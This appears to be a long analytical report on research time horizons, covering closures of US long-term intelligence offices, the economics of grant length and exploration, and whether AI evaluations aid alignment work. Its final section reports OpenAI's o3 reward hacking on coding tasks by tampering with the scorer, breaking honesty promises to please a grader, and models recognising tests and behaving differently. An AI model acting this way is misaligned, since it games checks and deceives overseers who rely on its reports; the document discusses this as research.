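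Critics gave a different explanation. Former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, argued in QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. ODNI did not publish the draft, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

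The publication schedule may have made the group easier to attack. Its staff worked on the report for months under one president and usually released it in the first months of the next presidency. When the White House changed parties, the new officials received a report about the next twenty years from people who had just been working for their opponents.

As part of her reorganisation, Gabbard also told IARPA, the agencies' research funding body, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that "may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' needs. This is a much more direct rejection of long-term work than anything in the fact sheet about the Strategic Futures Group.

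### The council loses its staff

The council did not do much better. In May 2025, Gabbard dismissed its acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Curlee and Feinberg say in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026) that Collins had refused to rethink an assessment that undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office described the dismissals as a step against the "weaponization" of intelligence, according to International Business Times.

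More people left in June 2026 under Bill Pulte, the acting director. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reported that about 20 of the council's staff had been forced out or chosen to leave, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. Senator Tom Cotton, who had long wanted a smaller ODNI, supported sending career officers back to their home agencies. Several former officials agreed that the office was too big but thought Pulte was cutting it haphazardly. By July the ODNI had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 staff it had in January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

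The council was easy to shrink because it relied on borrowed staff. Pulte could send a CIA analyst on loan to ODNI back to her agency without firing her. The reliance on borrowed staff may also make the damage easier to repair. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, wants the office to return to its traditional functions, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). By November he was asking some of the borrowed officers to come back, according to *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). There is no public sign that he plans to revive the Strategic Futures Group, which would be harder because a new team would have to start the research again.

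### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

In 1973, the year Colby abolished the Office of National Estimates, the Nixon administration created the Office of Net Assessment in the Pentagon. The new office compared American forces with those of possible enemies and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until January 2015 and advised the secretary of defense directly.

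CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the office had only about a dozen staff but a research budget of roughly $20 million. Much of that money paid for work by outside contractors. This probably protected long-term research well, since an official who wanted a quick answer could not easily take a contractor off a study. CNAS credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance. But CNAS was arguing against closing the office, so it had little reason to list forecasts that turned out badly.

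Even this office's influence often depended on the defense secretary's priorities and relationship with its director, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Other secretaries were less interested, and the office survived a threat to its budget in 2013.

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo, which Breaking Defense obtained and reported in *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025), moved civilian staff to other "mission critical positions", sent military staff back to their services and cancelled related contracts. The official statement, which Small Wars Journal (2025) reproduced, also promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities.

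According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, suggested that the Office of Net Assessment would reopen with a focus on the most "pressing national security challenges" but did not explain how its work would change. Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason for the closure, because the office's research budget was roughly one dollar in every 40,000 of the about $850 billion the Pentagon spends each year. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, warned that the closure would shift the Pentagon's attention to short-term priorities, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategies and make a miscalculation more likely.

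Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a lower status and a smaller budget, according to *Office of Net Assessment*, an encyclopaedia entry that cites The Washington Post. In June 2026, a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials still included Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The two sources could both be right if the office exists but its director no longer holds a senior post. In that case, the office has lost some of the direct access to the secretary that had been its main source of influence.

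### Did isolation help?

The table compares the four groups. The entries are judgements, because the agencies publish little about their budgets or how they assign work.

| Group | Separate staff | Separate budget | Senior reader who wanted the product | Freedom from daily tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of National Estimates | Yes | No, part of the CIA | Not reliably under Nixon | High | Abolished after 23 years |
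| National Intelligence Council | Partly, many on loan | No, relied on the CIA and later ODNI | Yes, but often for quick answers | Low after 2004 | Survives with far fewer staff |
| Strategic Futures Group | Yes, within the council | None known | No consistent one | High | Closed in 2025 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Yes, about a dozen | Yes, about $20 million for research | Depended on the secretary | High | Closed after 52 years, then restored in reduced form |

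Isolation seems to have protected long-term analysis while a group existed. The three groups with few daily tasks could keep writing about the long term, whereas the council had to fit strategic analysis around White House requests. But isolation did little to protect the groups themselves. Colby closed the Office of National Estimates largely because it had become too distant, and *Global Trends* was admired around the world but had no supporter powerful enough to save it.

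Close contact with officials was not enough to protect the council, which was the least isolated of the four and still lost much of its staff. In one assessment, which the Washington Post revealed in March 2026, the council concluded that even a large American assault would probably not remove Iran's regime. According to Griffin, the administration would not say whether President Trump had heard this before he ordered the attack. Close contact also made the council's unwelcome conclusions harder to overlook, and Collins lost his job over one of them.

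The cuts of 2025 and 2026 are a poor test of whether isolation protects long-term analysis, because they also hit urgent work. Gabbard cut back offices that worked on cyber threats and foreign influence. Pulte mostly spared the National Counterterrorism Center at first, which might suggest that urgent work was safer, but Curlee and Feinberg cite a Politico report that he had asked for a list of roughly 300 people there who could be dismissed. A director who distrusts the whole organisation may close a long-term unit even if they have no view on long-term research.

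The Office of Net Assessment came closest to having both protection and influence. Its reader was powerful, but he had thousands of other people to ask about the day's events, so he did not need to ask this office. Its separate budget probably helped too. With only one such case, it is impossible to tell how much of the office's long life was due to its design and how much to Marshall, who ran it for more than 40 years.

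A government can also protect an analysis office by law. Australia's parliament did this in 1977 when it created the Office of National Assessments, an independent body that answered directly to the prime minister. By 2015 the office had 138 staff and a budget of A$54.7 million, and in 2018 the government replaced it with a larger agency. A memo like Hegseth's could not abolish an office created by law. But the Australian office also reported on current events, so the law protected the office without reserving staff time for long-term work. American law also provides for the National Intelligence Council, but that did not stop Pulte from sending its staff home.

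## How do funding horizons affect what scientists produce?

Scientists cite the papers they find useful, so economists have used publication dates and citations to compare researchers whose funders judge them early with researchers whose funders wait. In the best-known comparison, scientists with longer and freer funding produced roughly twice as many papers that ranked among the most cited. But they also had more money, more prestige and a very selective funder, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from having more time.

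### When is a new method worth trying?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) begins with a choice between repeating a known method and trying a new one. Suppose a researcher's known method succeeds half the time. There is a 50% chance that the new method succeeds 80% of the time; otherwise, it never succeeds. She can find out which only by trying it. Her first attempt with the new method therefore has a 40% chance of success, so if she has just one trial, she should use the known method.

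A second trial changes the answer. If the new method succeeds the first time, she knows it is the good kind and uses it again. If it fails, she returns to the known method. Her expected number of successes is

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02,

against 1.00 from using the known method twice. The advantage grows with more trials, because she has longer to use what she has learned:

| Trials | Known method throughout | New method first | Lowest first-trial chance that justifies the new method |
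|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 31% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 14% |

The last column comes from a condition that Manso derives for two trials and that extends to any number, *n*. Let *p* be the known method's chance of success, and *s* the new method's chance after one success. The new method is worth trying if its initial chance is at least

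*p* / [1 + (*n* − 1)(*s* − *p*)].

The length of her horizon also affects whether she should retry the new method after a failure. One failure cuts its chance of success on the next attempt to about 13%, so trying it again makes sense only if she has at least 11 trials left.

Her choice also depends on whether her funder tolerates early failure. Suppose she has two trials, but her funder will end her support if the first one fails. The new method then gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 expected successes and the known method gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, so she should choose the known method. A two-year grant that can be cancelled after a poor first year can therefore discourage exploration as much as a one-year grant.

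Manso then asks how to pay someone who might also be tempted to do nothing. The contract that best encourages exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder has to commit in advance, because it may want to stop paying after a bad first year. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people neglect work that nobody can measure, whereas in Manso's they may avoid a new method even when everyone can see whether it succeeded.

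The threat of dismissal has an uncertain effect in this model. It discourages idleness, but it also pushes people towards the known method.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he did not have good data in time. Four years later, he had the data, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

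*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tells this story and asks whether more scientists would take such risks if their funding made it easier. It compares the standard NIH grant, the R01, with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit.

An R01 pays for a particular project, typically for three to five years, and the money stops if NIH does not renew the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people instead of projects and lets them change direction. In the years the study covers, its first appointments usually lasted five years. The institute gave the scientists it appointed detailed advice from leading scientists, and it kept funding them for two years if it decided not to renew their appointments.

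The institute was also lenient at the first review. It ended 15.5% of appointments then and 28% at the second review, and a scientist's recent publications predicted only the second result. This is close to the contract that Manso recommends.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of runners-up, so they built a comparison group from 393 winners of prizes for promising young life scientists, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. The prizes were small enough that the winners still needed NIH grants.

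Before their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators had written an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To correct for this difference, the economists estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, *p*, from publications, NIH funding, sex, degree, type of laboratory and a few other characteristics. They dropped four investigators whom no prize winner resembled, and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

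They then weighted each prize winner in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of appointment, so someone with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which should cancel out fixed differences between individuals, such as a taste for hard problems. The table gives the extra output of the Howard Hughes investigators with and without the weights.

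| Papers | With weights (preferred estimate) | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | +39% | +19% |
| Top 5% by citations | +55% | +34% |
| Top 1% by citations | +97% | +44% |

The figure of 97% is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 23% to 215%.

The benefit also took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the Howard Hughes investigators published about as well as the other group, so a funder that judged its programme at that point would have concluded that it made no difference.

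If the investigators were taking more risks, they should have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked below everything the scientist had published before appointment. The investigators had 31–37% more flops than the prize winners, depending on the weights. But in the same comparisons, the investigators also published about 25% more papers overall, so their rate of flops per paper was only slightly higher, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The flop counts are therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than Azoulay and colleagues suggest.

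The evidence on new topics is a little better. The US National Library of Medicine labels papers with standard keywords, so researchers can use them to check whether a scientist has changed subject. Of the keywords on the investigators' later papers, 8.5% had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work. NIH reviewers gave the investigators' grant applications worse scores than the prize winners'. Perhaps the reviewers disliked exploratory work, though the investigators may also have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

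### Was it the funding or the people?

José Luis Ricón, in a critique on his blog Nintil, accepts that the Howard Hughes investigators were more successful but doubts that the programme was the main reason. The institute's judges could read nominees' papers and assess their plans, while the economists had only numbers. The economists' model explains only a small part of who won an appointment (its pseudo-R² is 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and Ricón doubts that the rest was random.

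Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Among 100 managers with excellent results over the past five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, and nobody can tell which from the results alone. Afterwards, the lucky ones fall back towards the average. If the institute's judges could recognise skill and the economists' weights did not capture it, the comparison group would contain more scientists who had merely been lucky. The weighted prize winners did produce fewer top papers in later years, as we would expect if Ricón is right. His explanation could also be why the weights more than double the estimated effect on the most cited papers.

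Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a committee that simply picked stars would not get more flops. The small change in flops per paper makes that argument less convincing. They also pointed out that universities nominated scientists, who could not apply on their own. Ricón replies that universities know what the institute likes and will nominate people who already want to explore.

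Ricón probably misreads the size of one difference. The investigators' keywords were newer than the prize winners' by an estimated 0.027, which he takes to be in years, or about ten days. An estimate in years could not be that precise with only 417 scientists, so the figure is almost certainly a proportion. The average keyword was about 23 years old, so a 2.7% difference is roughly seven months, which is still small.

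Prestige could have helped the investigators as well. Other scientists might cite a paper more often because a Howard Hughes investigator wrote it. In earlier work, Azoulay and others tested this with papers that investigators had published *before* their appointment, and found that the appointment raised citations to those papers only modestly. Prestige may matter more for recruitment. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners in the comparison group trained 90. Talented students who like to explore may have sought out Howard Hughes laboratories.

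The investigators also had more money than NIH-funded researchers and, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, published no more papers per dollar. Whether the programme is poor value for money depends on how much a breakthrough is worth compared with a larger number of ordinary papers.

The difference in the length of funding was smaller than it first appears. Azoulay and colleagues, using records that go back to the 1970s, described the typical NIH grant as lasting three years. However, *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* reports that 80% of the 5,467 R01 grants NIH awarded in 2015 ran for four or five years. The programmes differ more clearly in how long scientists can expect support to continue. Ricón puts the median for Howard Hughes investigators at 16 years, because the institute renews most appointments.

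The NIH Director's Pioneer Award gives some idea of what freedom can do without such a long commitment. It supports scientists for five years and lets them choose what to study. Nintil describes an official evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The experts rated the winners' work about as highly as that of Howard Hughes investigators, and higher than that of the award's unsuccessful finalists and of similar scientists with ordinary grants.

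This suggests that five years of freedom may achieve much of what a longer period does. But the finalists had been slightly less successful than the winners before the award, so selection is a problem here too. An earlier evaluation found that 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas at least partly anyway. The money spent on the award would also have produced about twice as many papers through randomly chosen ordinary grants.

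A funder with a fixed budget has to choose between a few generous grants and many smaller ones. Ricón cites a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. He objects that the model leaves out how this policy affects which projects scientists propose. Scientists propose what they expect to have time to finish, so a funder known for stopping projects early may never receive the most ambitious proposals.

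### Paying people to explore

An experiment can avoid selection bias by randomly assigning people to different rewards. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports laboratory experiments with 379 people, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe.

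| How the experimenters paid | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but the game stops after 10 rounds if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation for anyone who is stopped early | 65% |

The first three groups all had 20 rounds and differed only in whether and when their results affected their pay, so the experiment separates the effect of tolerating early failure from that of having more time. People who earned a share of profits from the beginning mostly made small adjustments to the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more but less carefully: 55% of them kept proper notes, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. The difference between the fixed wage and the ordinary profit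 share could be chance (*p* = 0.09), but the advantage of rewarding only later results is very unlikely to be.

The threat of an early end removed most of this advantage. Ederer and Manso say it was crucial that they had set the required profit low enough for people to reach without exploring. If people could not have reached it with the old recipe, the threat might have encouraged exploration instead.

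The experiment supports Manso's theory, but its sessions lasted about an hour and paid an average of $24. Participants did not have to choose a research problem without knowing whether it could be solved.

### What professors say they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, came closest to testing the effect of funding length on its own. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities and offered each a hypothetical grant, randomly varying the amount from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor chose from a list of five the two most important ways the grant would change their research. The options included taking more risk, working faster and moving in new directions.

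Doubling the length of a grant reduced the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. It raised the share who chose riskier projects by less than one point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

Doubling the length of a grant increased risk-taking by about seven points more among professors with tenure, who have permanent jobs, than among those without it. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may face a performance review so soon that a longer grant makes little difference. If so, a researcher's willingness to take risks depends mainly on the nearest deadline that could end their work.

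Professors with larger grants were more likely to expand projects they had already started and less likely to go in new directions, although the second effect may be due to chance. Money is therefore less likely to explain why the Howard Hughes investigators changed topics more often, though it could still explain why they published more.

Professors also said they valued money much more than time. On average, they would give up only about $57,000 of a $782,000 grant for each extra year to spend it. Most probably expected to continue their research by winning another grant later. Researchers might answer differently in a field where one or two funders pay for nearly everything.

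The survey's obvious weakness is that the grants were hypothetical. Nature noted that awarding actual grants would have been the most reliable test, but it was not feasible. Only 3.3% of invited professors completed the survey, although they resembled the rest in funding and publications. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a somewhat longer grant would do much by itself. Myers and Tham estimate that realistic changes in size or length would shift professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

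### When the results take too long

Some research is slow because of its subject, however long the funder is willing to wait. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer treatment in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. That takes much more time if the patients would have lived for many years anyway.

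Two prostate cancer trials illustrate the difference. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients with advanced disease, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early disease.

Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran 11,923 cancer trials open to patients whose disease had spread to distant parts of the body, but only 6,083 open to patients with localised cancer. About 10% of patients whose cancer has spread this far survive for five years, compared with about 70% of those with localised cancer. Just 523 trials tried to prevent cancer.

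These counts might reflect fewer scientific opportunities in early cancers rather than the effect of delay. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, for which regulators let companies test whether a drug restores healthy blood counts instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For these cancers, they found no tendency to do less research on patients with better survival. Delay also discouraged private trials more than public ones, which suggests that companies were more impatient than society should want. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these delays.

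Part of the reason is specific to drugs. A company usually files its patent when it discovers a drug, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition. The study cannot separate this effect from ordinary impatience, and patents probably matter little to alignment theorists.

The result for blood cancers may be more useful to AI safety, because it suggests that a measure that gives results sooner can draw researchers to a long-term problem without longer funding. But the measure has to be valid. Prostate cancer raises blood levels of a protein called PSA, but a drug that lowers PSA might not help patients live longer. Doctors can eventually check a substitute measure against survival, but alignment researchers cannot yet check theirs against the behaviour of much more capable systems, so they could spend years improving a score that has little to do with the problem.

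### Before and after tenure

Tenure gives a researcher about as long a horizon as science offers. In a 2025 *PNAS* study of how professors' research changes when they get tenure, Tripodi, Wang, Jones and colleagues found that publication rates rise sharply in the years before tenure and peak just before the decision. Afterward, professors in laboratory fields such as biology mostly keep up their pace, but in mathematics and sociology, output typically falls substantially.

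Professors with tenure try more novel work, as Manso's theory would predict, but they produce fewer "hits", which Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* defines as papers in the top 5% by citations for their year and subfield. People's research also changes as they get older, but Tripodi and colleagues compared professors at the same career stage who had received tenure in different years, which helps to separate the effect of tenure from that of age.

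Tenure and a Howard Hughes appointment are both associated with more novelty, but only the appointment is associated with more hits. This may be because tenure, like the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, protects people if they fail but gives them little extra reward if they succeed, whereas Howard Hughes investigators faced a demanding second review. The investigators also had larger budgets, and the institute had chosen them for their promise. Novel work may also take longer to attract citations, in which case a count of hits will undervalue it.

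This difference between fields matters for foundational alignment research because work like ARC's is closer to mathematics than to biology. When a biology professor tries something new, their students and staff keep producing papers, but a mathematician who tries something new may publish nothing. A funder cannot easily tell whether that mathematician is working or idle.

### Time, freedom or money?

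There is little evidence that longer funding by itself leads to better science. Myers and Tham varied grant length independently of everything else, but used hypothetical grants. The Howard Hughes programme combined long funding with freedom, money, feedback and prestige, and nobody has randomly assigned scientists to it. The evidence for tolerating early failure is stronger, because Ederer and Manso randomly assigned that tolerance and paid participants real money, although the participants were not scientists.

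Evaluations could crowd out foundational research even when funding is long-term. A theorist with a five-year grant who has to help test every new model still has a short horizon, because the next release is never far away. A longer grant would not help her much. She would need permission to turn down the testing, and confidence that her employer would not hold a year without results against her.

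The Howard Hughes results may not transfer to a field as small as AI safety. The institute chose a few dozen people from all of American life science, whereas the 2025 headcount listed only 12 people in agent foundations and alignment theory, so a similar program there would have little room to be selective. Azoulay and colleagues also warned that detailed feedback takes up a great deal of leading scientists' time. In AI safety, the people best able to give it would be the senior researchers whom evaluators and theory groups already compete for.

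It would also be very hard to tell whether longer funding had worked. Suppose that each of the 12 theorists has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in five years, and that longer funding doubles it to 20%. The chance of at least one breakthrough would rise from 72% to 93%. That would be a large improvement, but a funder that saw one breakthrough could not tell whether the longer funding had caused it. Citations would be little help, since theory groups publish few papers and have a small audience.

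Finally, biologists can usually assume that their subject will still matter in ten years, but alignment researchers cannot be sure how long they have before much more capable systems arrive. In the two-trial example, trying the new method first is worthwhile only if the second trial is at least 83% likely to happen. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within a few years may be right to stay with a known method, even if offered a ten-year grant.

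## Does evaluating new models help alignment research?

Testing a new model takes time away from long-term alignment research, but it may also reveal something that needs explaining. Evaluation would then complement that research, especially if it also attracted money and people that theoretical work could not. The best evidence for this is two problems that evaluators reported in 2025 and that alignment researchers were studying by 2026.

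### From cheating to pleasing the grader

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tasks. In one task, METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also prevented the scoring program from timing it properly.

In tests before o3's release, METR found that the model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another suite, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program there. The model did not seem to have misunderstood what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the work would help scientists.

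METR noticed all this because an evaluator has to know whether a score is genuine. It warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating might only teach it to cheat less visibly. It hoped developers would study how to train models not to do anything they know their developers would disapprove of.

Thirteen months later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated a possible cause. They work at Apollo Research and OpenAI. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. These two tendencies look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things, so the researchers separated them in three steps:

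1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders or users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and checked whose preference each one followed.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time. They then applied it to versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

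| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the comparison mostly shows that it became honest when it had reason to think honesty would benefit it. The result comes from one training run, and the trend varied in strength across the other tests.

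It is harder to say how much evaluators contributed to this research. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence of the problem in current models, but they also cite developers' reports and their own earlier research. METR's 2025 post itself mentions an OpenAI finding that models trained not to cheat sometimes cheat more cleverly. Researchers would probably have studied cheating without METR, though perhaps later or with less outside evidence.

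### Models that recognise tests

Goldowsky-Dill, Balesni and colleagues reported the other problem in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (March 2025): in many of Apollo Research's tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning contained signs that it thought the situation was artificial. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Apollo published this unfinished work quickly because other evaluators might need it.

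By October 2025, Apollo and OpenAI had tried to train o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. A talk about the project, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), reported a significant reduction in scheming, but some of it may have come from models recognising the tests. The training also carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) then studied how this awareness develops. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task. OpenAI reported that metagaming increased in both games and evaluations while it was training o3 to be more capable. Making tests more realistic may therefore not be enough. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming.

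The problem also influenced the design of the July 2026 study. If researchers tell a model what a grader prefers, it may treat the statement as a test, as GPT-5.5 did. Højmark and colleagues therefore used training documents instead, and they think the same method could measure other tendencies that models hide or change during tests. Jérémy Scheurer was an author of both this study and Apollo's 2025 note, and the rough observation in that note contributed to the new evaluation method within 16 months.

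Both examples led to incremental research, so they don't show that evaluations help foundational research. A theorist might learn from them that good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives, but ARC was already trying to estimate risk from a model's internals for much the same reason.

### Is better measurement most of the progress?

A long reply to *PSA*, apparently by Christiano, suggests that the best way to work on alignment might be to develop "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. He finds it very plausible that better scientific understanding and measurement tools are "most of the action". Christiano runs a theory group, so he has no obvious interest in exaggerating the value of measurement.

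Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, takes a similar view on practical grounds. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) says models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. He thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments, rather than "one clever idea", to find ways of using more computing power to make models more honest, better at following people's intentions and easier to monitor.

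Such experiments require measuring whether a model has improved. But a pre-deployment evaluation usually measures one finished model, while an experiment compares versions that differ in a known way. Højmark and colleagues needed unreleased versions of o3 to show that its attention to the grader grew during training, which METR's tests of the finished model could not have shown. Barak's argument therefore supports measuring models often during research more than it supports testing every model before release.

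His optimism also depends on models not scheming much, which lets developers use models to monitor one another. He writes that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. METR found some support for this view when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. AI agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

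METR gave little weight to standard tests of models' tendencies in reaching this conclusion. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls misalignment evaluations "still nascent". So the evaluations that could help alignment researchers most are among the least developed.

### Money, staff and political attention

Governments have paid for evaluation on a scale they probably would not have considered for alignment theory. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams after November 2023. It now also leads the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. This is the clearest case of an organisation set up to evaluate models later bringing money to alignment. The British government might have created the fund anyway, but the institute was an obvious place to put it because it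 already employed AI safety specialists.

Leicht explains that politicians find evaluation easy to support because it seems scientifically neutral, appeals to people with different views on AI and costs companies little as long as the requirements stay modest. A theory group has nothing comparable to offer a minister who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous.

Political attention can also cause trouble. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. The same movement funds a lot of alignment research, so these attacks could also hurt theorists.

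People have moved in both directions. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability company, according to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate technique, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Like Christiano's career, these moves show that some people can do both jobs, which both sides of the argument assume. Evaluation could bring newcomers into alignment research or take experienced researchers away from it, and a few well-known careers can't show which is more common.

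The same moves create conflicts of interest, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company's alignment team has a reason not to embarrass the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a set of independence rules for evaluators because their employment check doesn't cover recent jobs at AI companies or pending job offers.

### Looking where the light is

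John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the field mostly works on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. On this view, evaluations and experiments on current models may produce many results without bringing anyone closer to aligning a superintelligent system.

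Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, even when it could fool the people checking it. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, which Wentworth considers easier but unlikely to solve the main problem. Bob produces results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

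Differences in how many people stay can have a large effect over time. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 30% of the first group and 80% of the second stay each year, then after three years about one person is still working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones. This happens without anyone switching between the groups or having to help with an evaluation.

Wentworth argues that selection also happens inside companies, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer safety researchers whose theories permit it. He also offers a psychological explanation, which is that a newcomer who sees no way to begin on a hard problem may turn to an easier one and justify the choice afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the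 existing field.

One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation. If a hard problem is ten times as important but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, she should choose the easier one. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS training programme, and relayed alignment researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor but a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer found Wentworth's account of people avoiding hard problems insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution.

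Wentworth does not claim that evaluations cause the neglect of foundational research. In his examples, Bob chooses an easy alignment technique to study, and Alice leaves for governance. If Wentworth is right, closing every evaluator would mostly send people to other tractable work. But evaluations could strengthen the pull toward such work, because they give researchers who are stuck another job with visible results.

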